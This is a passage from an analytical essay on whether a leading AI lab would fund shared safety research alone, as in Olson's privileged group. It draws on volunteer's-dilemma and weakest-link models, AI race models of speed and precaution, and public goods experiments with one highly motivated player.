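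Their model excludes members willing to pay for everything alone, so it does not test the idea of a privileged group directly. But rising costs matter to such groups too. A lab probably loses more work by moving its hundredth specialist to safety than by moving its first. Suppose that in the original four-lab example a lab supplying *t* units pays *t*²/32 for them, instead of *t*. The largest lab would still buy 16 units if it were alone, but the others now contribute too because their first units are cheap. Together the four supply about 29 units, each in proportion to its share of the benefit. That is 40 percent of the best amount, compared with 16 percent before. Olson's picture of one payer and several free riders therefore depends a good deal on the assumption that costs are constant.

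### When any lab could pay and each one waits

Some research is all or nothing, and a second copy of it is worthless. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) describes a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide a good for everyone. Each player would rather pay than go without but hopes somebody else will pay, like the two labs facing a start-up cost. One example in Diekmann (1993) is the investment decision of two or more members of Olson's privileged group who could each afford the good.

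Let the good be worth *b* to each of *n* players and cost a volunteer *c*, which is less than *b*. There are *n* stable outcomes in which exactly one player volunteers, but players who cannot communicate have no way of choosing among them. If they all behave alike, each must volunteer at random. Let *q* be the chance that a given player stays out. Someone who volunteers gains *b* − *c* for certain. Someone who waits gains *b* unless all the others wait too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n* − 1). The two choices are equally good when *q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*n*, or

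(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If the cost is half the benefit, two players each volunteer half the time, and the chance that neither does is 25 percent. With ten players, each volunteers only about 7 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to about 46 percent. On average each player gains *b* − *c*, the same as if it always volunteered.

The $1 billion research programme described at the start was worth $2 billion, twice its cost, to the largest lab. If two labs each stood to gain that much and chose without knowing the other's plans, there would be a 25 percent chance that neither would fund it. If the programme were worth ten times its cost to every lab, the chance of it going unfunded would fall to 1 percent with two labs and 8 percent with ten.

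When labs differ, the random solution has the odd result that the lab that values the programme less is more likely to pay for it. Suppose the programme is worth $4 billion to one lab and $2 billion to another. The keener lab will be unsure whether to pay only if the other is already fairly likely to, so the less keen lab volunteers three quarters of the time and the keener one only half. It seems more plausible that both labs would expect the keener one to pay. Inequality would then help the group by making it clear who should act, which is a different reason from Olson's.

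The formula should not be read as a forecast for AI labs. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that larger groups in experiments ended up without a volunteer less often, contrary to the theory. AI labs can also talk to each other, and Diekmann noted in 1985 that the game has a definite rational answer only when players can communicate freely. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2023) study a related problem in which success needs several participants. They find that when success becomes less likely as the group grows, a simple organisation slows the decline considerably.

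Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, distinguish people who will act only as a last resort from those who want to be the one who acts. The second group gets enough satisfaction from doing the job to at least offset the burden. Similarly, a lab that gains enough in reputation from producing a safety technique has no reason to hold back, even if its rivals are willing to pay for the work.

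A lab can also hold back deliberately so that another lab pays. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2002) considers what happens when one player can commit itself before the other chooses. With only the two largest of the four labs, and constant costs again, the second-largest buys 9 units for itself if the largest irrevocably commits to funding nothing. The largest then gains 24 without paying, compared with 16 if it had paid for 16 units. Olson doubted that a large member could shift the burden in this way, but he was thinking of threats it might later abandon. If the other lab were instead the smallest, which would buy only 1 unit, the largest would gain 8 by refusing to pay and 16 by paying, so it would pay. A privileged group is therefore more dependable if one lab values the research far more than the others do than if two labs value it about equally.

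### Adding up, the best effort and the weakest link

Olson assumed that contributions add up. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this rule with two others, which Blomquist and colleagues apply to AI safety. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, as when a city has a single wall and its safety depends on the wall's lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when a city has several walls and its safety depends on the highest one.

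Varian applied the rules to the reliability of computer systems, where each person weighs the value of a working system against the cost of effort. When reliability depends on total effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, as Big Atlantis did. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the lowest ratio determines how reliable the system is, because working harder than that person would achieve nothing.

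Applied to the original four labs, which would buy 16, 9, 4 and 1 units alone, the rules give these results.

| How contributions combine | What the labs supply | Best for the four labs |
|---|---|---|
| They add up | 16 units in total, all from the largest lab | 100 in total |
| The best one counts | 16 units if the largest lab supplies them, 9 if the second does | 100 from one lab |
| The worst one counts | At most 1 unit from each lab | 6.25 from each lab |

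The claim that one rich lab is enough is strongest for best-shot problems, where only the largest contribution counts, such as discovering a new way to make models robust. But Hirshleifer found that undersupply is worse under this rule than when contributions add up. If the second-largest lab has already produced 9 units, the largest cannot add 7 more to reach 16. It would have to pay for all 16 itself, and the improvement over 9 is too small to justify that, so it stays out. Varian treats the two rules as equivalent and expects the member that wants the good most to supply it, but in this example either of the two largest labs could end up the sole supplier. Testing models for faults is more like addition, since two teams that look in different places will usually find more faults than one team would.

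Protection from a catastrophe that any lab could cause is closer to the weakest-link case. The largest lab would take 16 units of care if the others did the same, but the smallest stops at 1, and under the weakest-link rule any care beyond that is wasted. The rule exaggerates, because a careful lab still removes the danger from its own systems. But if three labs each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a fourth has a 10 percent chance, the combined risk is about 12.7 percent, and making the three careful labs perfectly safe would lower it only to 10 percent.

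Hirshleifer nonetheless found that undersupply tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule. A member that contributes less lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, so it does not benefit from free riding. Four equal labs would each want to supply 6.25 units, exactly the best amount, although they might still settle on less if each expected the others to do less. Inequality causes problems because the least interested lab sets the standard, so one very keen lab cannot help the group as it would if contributions added up.

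A rich lab could instead pay the laggard to do more. In the example, raising the smallest lab from 1 unit to 4 would cost that lab 3 and benefit it by only 2, so it would need a subsidy of 1. The second and third labs would willingly match the increase. After paying for their own extra care, the largest lab would gain 5 and the second would gain 3, so either could afford the subsidy, but each might wait for the other to offer it. This is another volunteer's dilemma, in which the volunteer must also pay a commercial rival and check that the rival spends the money on safety.

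Varian analyzed legal remedies that do not rely on voluntary funding. When the outcome depends on total effort, a fine equal to the others' losses can produce the right amount of effort if it falls on whoever can prevent failure at the lowest cost. Under the weakest-link rule, liability for failure is generally not enough, and a court has to set a standard of care.

The effect of adding more labs also depends on which rule applies. Varian supposes that participants are drawn at random, each with a different cost of effort. A larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally able and also someone exceptionally reluctant, so reliability rises with numbers when efforts add up and falls when it depends on the weakest participant. More labs might therefore bring both more discoveries and more danger. For example, if each lab had a 10 percent chance of being reckless, the chance of at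 least one reckless lab would be 27 percent in a field of three and 65 percent in a field of ten.

Olson expected small members of a group to exploit large ones, but the reverse can also happen when members create a shared harm instead of paying for a shared benefit. Suppose a large lab could release ten risky models and a small lab four. Each release earns its owner 3 and costs each lab 2 in expected losses from an accident. Every release is profitable for the lab that makes it, so both labs release everything, and each bears losses of 28 from the 14 releases. The large lab earns 30 and gains 2 overall, while the small lab earns 12 and loses 16 overall. Their combined payoff would be higher if neither released anything, but the large lab would lose by agreeing to that unless the small one paid it.

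## Models of AI labs that share a risk and race each other

In the example of risky releases, each lab earned 3 from a release whatever the other lab did, but real labs take customers, staff and investors from one another, and the first to build a much stronger model may take most of them. Olson analysed firms' rivalry and their common interests separately, but a lab deciding how much safety research to fund has to weigh them together. Its rivals will read the results, and it could have used the same researchers and computers to improve its own models.

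Several economists and philosophers have modelled AI labs that share a risk and race each other. Most of these models cover how fast the labs will go or how careful they will be, but few cover who will pay for research that everyone can use. Their results therefore bear on the privileged-group argument indirectly.

### Safety as lost ground

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. A version appeared in a journal in 2016, and later work on AI races still starts from this model. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values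 its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team gives up a small amount of precaution, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s·e* more to it than losing to a rival. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

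*s* = *μ*/(*e·n*).

With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams take half of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. Halving *e*, the enmity between teams, lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technologies or discoveries. In their account, sharing helps because it builds trust, and it has no direct effect on the safety of any team's system.

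More information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams know their own capabilities, the risk rises from 50 percent to 67 percent. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes precautions equal to its lead divided by *e*, so it is more careful when it is further ahead. This resembles Olson's view that inequality helps a group, except that the leader takes precautions only in its own project.

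Adding teams does not always increase the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

### What a month of delay is worth to one lab

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines the shared risk and the rivalry in one condition. The model covers the period from when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when one surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs are identical, and each puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research, chooses a constant share for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

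Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a lab that moves slowly knows more when it reaches each dangerous level of capability, although it also spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything the labs stood to earn. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth *B* and one of them also wins a prize worth *Π*. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize. In Gan's calibration, a lab that arrives a year ahead of two rivals that are tied wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

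Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe, so a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year comes to 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A lab considering a delay weighs *V* against what it would lose.

1. With *N* labs, each lab's models carry one *N*th of the industry's hazard. If one lab delays by a month and the others don't, the hazard falls by only *V*/*N*.
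2. The lab receives its profits a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, *r*. It also loses ground in the contest, which costs it *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Here *κ* measures how much a head start counts, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs could earn.
3. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle that *V* has to reach:

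*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

A rule that delayed every lab together would have a hurdle of *r*, because the whole hazard would fall and no lab's odds of winning would change. The hurdle for a lab deciding alone is higher by the contest term plus the hazard externality, (*N* − 1)*r*, which arises because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, that hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

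The table shows the results for a prize worth three times one lab's ordinary business. Gan caps capability research at 95 percent of computing power because safety takes the other 5 percent.

| | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period, months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
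| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The row for three racing labs is an input to the model. Gan took the 75 percent risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that three labs would put half of their computing power into capability research. The other rows follow from that choice. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the hurdle for three labs falls to 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent.

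The rivalry and the hazard externality make each other worse. Awarding the prize by lottery would cut the risk from 75 to 12 percent. If the labs kept the contest but each counted all the hazard from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 percent. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard in effect gives triple weight to every reason for speed, including the prize.

The size of the disaster does little to slow such a race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Every player faces the same possible loss, so the loss cancels out when a player compares deploying now with deploying later. The paper also cites Growiec and Prettner, who find that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing the risk. The labs in Gan's model respond somewhat more to what they could lose. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's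 value instead of half, three racing labs would use about 8 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the risk would be 49 percent.

Even if a loss cancels out of a lab's decision about timing, it still matters when the lab decides whether to fund research that would make the loss less likely. A lab could reasonably race and fund shared safety research at the same time, so evidence that labs are racing doesn't show that none of them gains enough from the research to pay for it.

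### Whether more labs make the race worse

In Gan's main version, fragmentation raises both parts of the hurdle. Going from two labs to three adds 0.25 percentage points to the hazard externality and 3 points to the contest term. Both rise mainly because each lab counts less of its hazard's effect as the number of labs grows, from half with two labs to a third with three and a quarter with four. The private reward for speed barely changes, since arriving a month earlier is worth 2.5 percent to each of two labs, 2.75 percent to each of three and 2.66 percent to each of four.

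This depends on holding the industry's total hazard constant at a given pace, so that adding a fourth lab makes each of the other three less dangerous. Gan also calculates the case where each lab carries a fixed amount of hazard. With the same prize, the hurdle is then 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. The hurdle falls after three labs because each lab's chance at the prize shrinks while its ordinary business does not, so the prize is a smaller part of what it stands to lose. Five labs would each choose the same pace as two, but together they would create two and a half times as much hazard. Total risk still rises with the number of labs, from one to five, in all of Gan's calibrated cases.

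The version with fixed hazards seems more realistic, because three companies' models don't become safer when a fourth company trains a frontier model. In that version, adding labs increases the danger mainly because an accident can start in more places, and it has no clear effect on how hard each lab races.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume instead that the industry has a fixed pool of resources. Firms in their model race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same pool is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and less to safety, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. A new firm in this model is more like a lab that hires researchers away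 from an established one, whereas Gan's entrants bring their own computers.

They also find a critical market size, above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose that AGI brings a 20 percent chance of a disaster costing every firm 100, and that otherwise the winner gains 60. The prize is then worth 48 on average. Each of two equal firms expects 24 − 20, or 4. With three firms each expects 16 − 20, or −4, so all three would rather AGI never arrived. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still expects to lose 20, so nobody drops out. (The example keeps the chance of disaster fixed, whereas in the model it rises with the number of firms.)

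The effect of extra resources on safety also depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical size. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources may also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each has room to spend on safety as well as speed. Above the critical size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A rich leading lab is therefore a more plausible funder of safety work in a small industry than in a crowded one, which fits Olson's expectation, though for a different reason.

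In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions give a player a better chance of winning, and the player with the loosest restrictions alone determines the chance of a catastrophe. Anyone stricter can relax to the same level without adding danger, so all players choose the same level in every stable outcome where they do not randomise. The player who most wants to win determines how strict that level can be. A lab that feared a catastrophe far more than its rivals did would have no influence on the outcome.

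Hirshleifer's relatively hopeful result for weakest-link problems mostly doesn't hold in these models, because a player that holds back falls behind its rivals. If a small technical advantage is decisive enough, every player abandons restrictions, even when the prize is tiny compared with the loss.

In Polborn's model, however, two rivals are the most dangerous number, provided that the player who most values winning values it less than it fears the catastrophe. Suppose winning is worth half as much as the catastrophe would cost, and each player's odds of winning are proportional to the strength of its technology. Two players will then keep loosening their restrictions as long as loosening by a further 1 percent lowers the chance of survival by less than 0.10 percent. The limit is 0.083 percent with four players and 0.043 percent with ten, because a small advantage is less likely to decide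 a contest with more players. The loosest player alone sets the danger, so it bears the full effect of its choice on its own survival, however many rivals it has. Gan's main version lacks this restraint, which largely explains why the two models differ on how the number of rivals affects the danger.

### When better safety research leads to faster racing

If a lab pays for a safety breakthrough and shares it with everyone, its rivals could use it to reduce their risk, or they could respond by going faster. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive tool from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models what happens after researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every relevant company and government. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical research alone may not be enough to make AI safe.

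In Gan's model, when safety research becomes 25 percent more productive at every lab, the labs raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 66 percent, rather than to the 63 percent it would reach if the labs kept to their old pace. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. The labs speed up because, with greater safety knowledge, another month of delay removes less risk, while the prize for arriving early is as large as before.

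If every lab is required to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs again put all the rest into capability research, leaving nothing for customers. The risk still falls a long way, to 54 percent. Gan thinks safety audits like those in the White House accord of September 2026 could at most reduce risk by raising this share, because they don't limit speed.

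More productive safety research can also lead the labs to slow down, which reduces the risk further. When research is a quarter less productive than in the main version, the labs learn too little from waiting to make it worthwhile, and they race at the 95 percent cap with an 89 percent risk. Raising productivity from there to the normal level would cut the risk by 11 points if the labs held their pace at 50 percent, but the risk falls by 14 points because they also slow down. If the labs learned nothing from research, even a common rule would not slow them, since a longer wait would only prolong their exposure.

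So a lab that funds shared research may not get the full reduction in risk that the research makes possible. How much it loses depends on how useful safety research already is. In Gan's figures, rivals' reactions remove at most about a third of the reduction, which weakens Olson's argument but does not defeat it. However, these figures come from one calibrated model, in which all labs improve together and none can choose to spend more on safety.

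### When two labs can hold back

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why two companies that both want to stop might keep going.

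In this model, two firms develop at the same speed until one of them stops for good. Developing more advanced technology brings a rising risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but using what they already have adds no risk. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 3 percent if its rival stood still, but by only 1 percent if both went on. Together they should stop when the monthly risk reaches 1 percent. Each may carry on past that point because it judges the next month as if its rival were about to stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can continue until the risk reaches 3 percent but no further, because a firm that stops then can count on its rival to do the same.

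If firms learn of each other's decisions only after a long delay, both may race until the disaster happens. They are certain to do so if each has too little trust that its rival is rational. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and so each prefers to stop second. Each firm is free riding on the other's restraint, much like the two labs that each waited for the other to pay a start-up cost. This problem disappears if detection is fast enough.

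In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, so a pause can be temporary. Safety advances at a fixed rate that neither firm controls, and danger arises only when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of it. Suppose that racing together would raise each firm's profits by 20 percent a year and that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms slow down to keep pace with safety, each gives up 10 percentage points of annual profit growth. Both are better off slowing down if the average annual risk of disaster from racing, suitably weighted over time, is more than about 10 percent.

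At low levels of risk, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. At high levels, only the safe pace is stable. Restraint can last because if one firm pulls ahead, its rival races to catch up, so the lead is temporary. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

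Faster safety progress widens the range of conditions in which the firms hold back. This result is more favourable for shared research than Gan's, because the firms use better safety to develop faster without letting the danger rise. But even if safety advanced almost as fast as the firms could race, they might still race each other when the risk was not too high. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits, and they note that firms would cooperate more easily if they cared about wider losses.

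In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than an agreement would. If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what the full rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more hopeful result, which UChicago Harris describes as showing that a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too, and that all of them may gain. In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one lab slows down slightly depends on the prize, and they may even speed up if the prize is small relative to the labs' ordinary business.

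### Competition that rewards safety

All these models assume that a lab that speeds up gets the benefits, while an accident harms everyone. Tsoy instead examines a market where the company that sells an unsafe product suffers for it. For example, if a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses its reputation or pays a fine. Safety training makes such accidents rarer, which lowers the agency's costs and helps it take sales from competitors.

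The sellers spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each counts the sales it wins but ignores the profits its competitors lose. If their products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, a small cut in one seller's accident costs is worth about 1.3 times as much to that seller as to the whole industry when there are two sellers, and 2.3 times as much when there are five.

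The company that provides the underlying model is more like Olson's large member. Its safety training helps every seller, so the sellers do less of their own. With enough sellers, the provider may do so much that they stop completely. But the provider gains from its spending only through the access fees it can negotiate. Suppose it charges for subscriptions and can bargain for half of the value it creates. If its safety training also has square-root returns, and the sellers still do some training themselves, it buys only a quarter of the best amount for the industry. The arithmetic is the same as for the lab that received 40 percent of the benefit and bought 16 percent of the best amount.

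Tsoy's results are good reason to doubt that competition always reduces spending on safety, though fiercer competition can lower the total in this model by leaving the sellers less profit to protect. The sellers are identical, the provider doesn't compete with them, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The contrast with the race models depends on who bears the loss. A customer can leave the travel agency after a bad answer, but a catastrophe may ruin careful and careless labs alike, so safety gives a lab no similar advantage over its rivals.

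### Unequal labs and shared safety knowledge

Olson's argument requires labs with unequal stakes, each deciding how much to spend on research that makes every lab's systems safer. None of these models includes both that decision and a race. The models by Polborn and by Armstrong and colleagues allow players to differ, but each player controls only its own precautions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let each firm choose how much of its own resources to spend on safety, but their model includes no research that rivals can use. Gan treats the labs' safety effort as fixed, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a temporary pause, safety improves on its own. Tsoy's model includes a provider that pays for safety that benefits others, but the provider is not racing a rival.

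Gan also considers the sharing of capability findings, which make models more powerful. If every lab published these findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each would weigh the full hazard that its research added. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. This result requires complete and immediate publication. Labs that published their safety findings but kept their capability findings secret would still race each other.

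Companies can also learn about safety by watching one another. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a new AI system immediately or test it first. A release shows whether the system is safe, and because the firms' technologies are similar, the rival also learns something about its own. When being first is valuable, both may release too early. But when private tests are poor and the technologies are nearly alike, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk, so that they release fewer systems than would maximise their joint profit. The firms free ride on safety knowledge, as Olson would expect. But they produce that knowledge by exposing the public to an untested system, so more of it isn't necessarily better for everyone else.

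*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) comes closest to modeling a lab's choice of whether to share. In the model, a lab that discovers a dangerous capability can warn the people who defend against it. But a rival may infer from the warning that the lab has made progress, and make its next research investment sooner. More advanced labs lose more when a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. This runs against the hope that the leading lab will contribute the most. A subsidy for reporting would produce more warnings, but each one would be more likely to speed up the rival.

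Ding also finds that if a lab issues warnings only to prevent a shared accident, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk even after the rival reacts, because otherwise the lab would have kept quiet. The same reasoning applies to a lab that pays for published research only to protect itself, as long as it judges its rivals' response correctly. Its decision to pay would be evidence that it expects the research to do more good than harm. This inference does not hold for a lab that publishes to attract recruits.

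*Information in risky technology races*, a summary of another race model, suggests sharing safety knowledge with the leader to discourage it from cutting corners. It also warns against relying too heavily on any one model, including the one it summarizes. The models differ on the effect of the number of labs, which is a good reason to heed that warning.

A rough calculation can still show how racing might change Olson's result. In the original four-lab example, shared research was worth 8√*T* to the largest lab, which bought 16 units for a net gain of 16. Suppose faster racing cancels 30 percent of the safety benefit, near the middle of Gan's range. The research is then worth 5.6√*T* to the lab, and it buys 7.8 units. Suppose also that each unit takes researchers away from improving the lab's own models, and that losing ground to rivals as a result raises the cost of each unit by half. The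 lab then buys only 3.5 units.

When one lab loses ground in the race, another gains it, so the four labs together lose nothing. The best amount of research for the group is 49 units, and the largest lab buys 7 percent of that, compared with 16 percent without the race. It still funds some research alone, but its net gain falls from 16 to about 5. A start-up cost of 6 would now stop it, whereas without the race it would come out ahead at any start-up cost below 16.

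## Laboratory experiments with one highly motivated contributor

In Olson's theory and the race models, what a lab should do depends on what it stands to gain. Experimental economists put people in a similar position, with real money at stake, and record what they do. They usually use the public goods game, in which each player receives some tokens and privately decides how many to put into a common pot. Players keep the full value of any token they hold back, while each token in the pot pays every player a fixed return.

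In a group of three with a return of 0.5, each token a player contributes pays 0.5 to every member, so the contributor loses 0.5 while the group receives 1.5. A player who cares only about money therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do. If each player starts with 20 tokens, each finishes with 20 when nobody contributes and 30 when everybody contributes everything. In practice, players usually contribute a substantial amount at first and less in later rounds.

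The group becomes privileged when one player's return is greater than 1, because that player makes a profit on every token contributed.

### A test of Olson's privileged group

Reuben and Riedl (2008), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, compared privileged groups with ordinary ones. They recruited 81 people at the University of Amsterdam, who played in fixed groups of three for ten rounds and each received 20 new tokens per round. In ordinary groups, every player had a return of 0.5. In privileged groups, one randomly chosen player had a return of 1.5 throughout, while the other two had 0.5. All players knew one another's returns.

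In some groups, players could also punish each other after seeing what the others had contributed. A player could spend one token to take three from someone else, up to 30 tokens from each person per round. The table gives average contributions per round.

| Group | Keen player, out of 20 | Each other player, out of 20 | Whole group, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no punishment | | 4.2 | 12.6 |
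| Privileged, no punishment | 17.0 | 4.5 | 26.0 |
| Ordinary, with punishment | | 15.7 | 47.2 |
| Privileged, with punishment | 18.4 | 9.3 | 37.1 |

Without punishment, the privileged groups contributed about twice as much as the ordinary ones, but only 43 percent of what they could have. Nearly all of the difference came from the highly motivated player. By the last round, the privileged groups' total had fallen to 20.4 tokens, about what Olson would predict, with one player giving everything and the others nothing.

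The keen players sometimes held tokens back, although each withheld token reduced every group member's earnings, including their own, by half a token. They gave less after rounds in which the others had given little. Reuben and Riedl interpret this as a way of disciplining free riders, although withholding could not single them out. The pattern disappeared when players could punish each other directly.

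Punishment added 35 tokens to the ordinary groups' total but only 11 to the privileged groups' total, which erased the privileged groups' advantage. They then gave less than the ordinary groups, but with only six groups of each kind the difference was not statistically significant.

How players used and responded to punishment is part of the explanation. Keen players punished the others with little regard for how much each had contributed. The others sometimes punished the keen player merely for having the higher return, especially in early rounds. When a player who had contributed nothing was punished, their next contribution rose only about half as much in a privileged group as in an ordinary one.

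This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was already there in the first round, before anyone had punished anyone. In that round, players with the low return gave 6.5 tokens in privileged groups and 12.8 in ordinary groups. The payoffs may explain the difference. As Reuben and Riedl (2007) noted in an earlier draft, if the keen player contributes everything and the other two contribute nothing, everyone earns 30 tokens. If the other two also contribute everything, they still earn 30 each, while the keen player earns 90. Their full cooperation would therefore have benefited only the keen player, whereas full cooperation in an ordinary group would have raised everyone's earnings.

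Punishment made earnings more unequal. The highly motivated player's earnings rose from 42 to 52 tokens a round, while the other two players' earnings fell from 28.5 to 24.

AI labs could do better than this if they agreed on how to divide the cost. In the earlier four-lab example, every lab gained when each paid in proportion to its share of the benefit. The smaller players in Amsterdam were not offered such a split, so their reluctance is weak evidence about how smaller labs would respond to one.

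### Valuing the good more, or producing it better

A player can have a high return either because they value the collective good more than the others do, like Reuben and Riedl's keen player, or because they are better at producing it. *Heterogeneity and cooperation* (Kölle, 2015) compared the two, again with groups of three and 20 tokens a round. In one version, the special player earned 1.5 from every token in the pot and the others earned 0.5, as in the Amsterdam experiment. In the other, all three valued the good equally, but each of the special player's tokens counted as three and so earned everyone 1.5.

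Special players had the same financial reason to contribute in both versions, since each token they gave brought them 1.5. The versions differed in who gained when the other players contributed.

| Special player's advantage | Earnings if only the special player contributes | Earnings if everyone contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Values the good more | 30 each | 90 for the special player, 30 for each of the others |
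| Produces the good better | 30 for the special player, 50 for each of the others | 50 each |

In both versions, the two ordinary players earn the same whether they both contribute everything or both contribute nothing. But their contributions create a large inequality when the special player values the good more, and remove an existing one when the special player is more productive.

The 138 players in Cologne behaved accordingly. In ten rounds without punishment, players gave an average of 9.5 tokens in ordinary groups, 9.6 in groups with a member who valued the good more, and 13.8 in groups with a more productive member. In ten further rounds with punishment, the averages were 16.5, 12.8 and 18.9, respectively. Before punishment began, the member who differed from the rest gave about 16 tokens in both kinds of unequal group. Most of the difference between those groups therefore came from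 the other members, who gave 6.4 alongside a member who valued the good more and 12.6 alongside a more productive one.

Kölle attributes this to how contributions affect other members' earnings. Where everyone benefited equally, players could agree on a norm and enforce it. Players punished those who gave less than they did in 73 percent of cases when one member was more productive, compared with 22 percent when one member valued the good more. Punished players responded in much the same way in every kind of group, whereas in the Amsterdam experiment they responded less strongly in privileged groups.

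The two experiments also had different results on whether a member who values the good more raises contributions when there is no punishment. In Amsterdam, groups with such a member gave 26 tokens, twice the 13 that ordinary groups gave. In Cologne, both kinds of group gave 29. The results differ because of the ordinary groups, since groups with such a member gave similar amounts in both cities. Having such a member seems to keep the group's contributions above a fairly steady minimum. Whether that improves on an ordinary group depends on how well people would have cooperated anyway.

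Disagreement about fair shares does not always prevent cooperation either. Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, asked participants how people with unequal returns ought to contribute, then sorted them into groups that agreed or disagreed. The groups that disagreed still cooperated. But people appear to prefer equal benefits when they have a choice. In the first experiment in *Equality and efficiency shape cooperation in multiple-public-goods provision problems*, players offered two public goods cooperated more on the one that paid everyone the same.

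A leading AI lab may differ from its rivals in both ways. A lab with more to lose in a catastrophe values shared safety research more, which is the advantage the privileged-group argument relies on. A leading lab probably also produces better research, because its staff have more computing power and can experiment on models that outsiders can't open up. Rivals who contribute are protecting a competitor's business if the leader's advantage is mainly its larger stake. But if its advantage is mainly better research, rivals get more from the leader's work and may be more willing to add their own.

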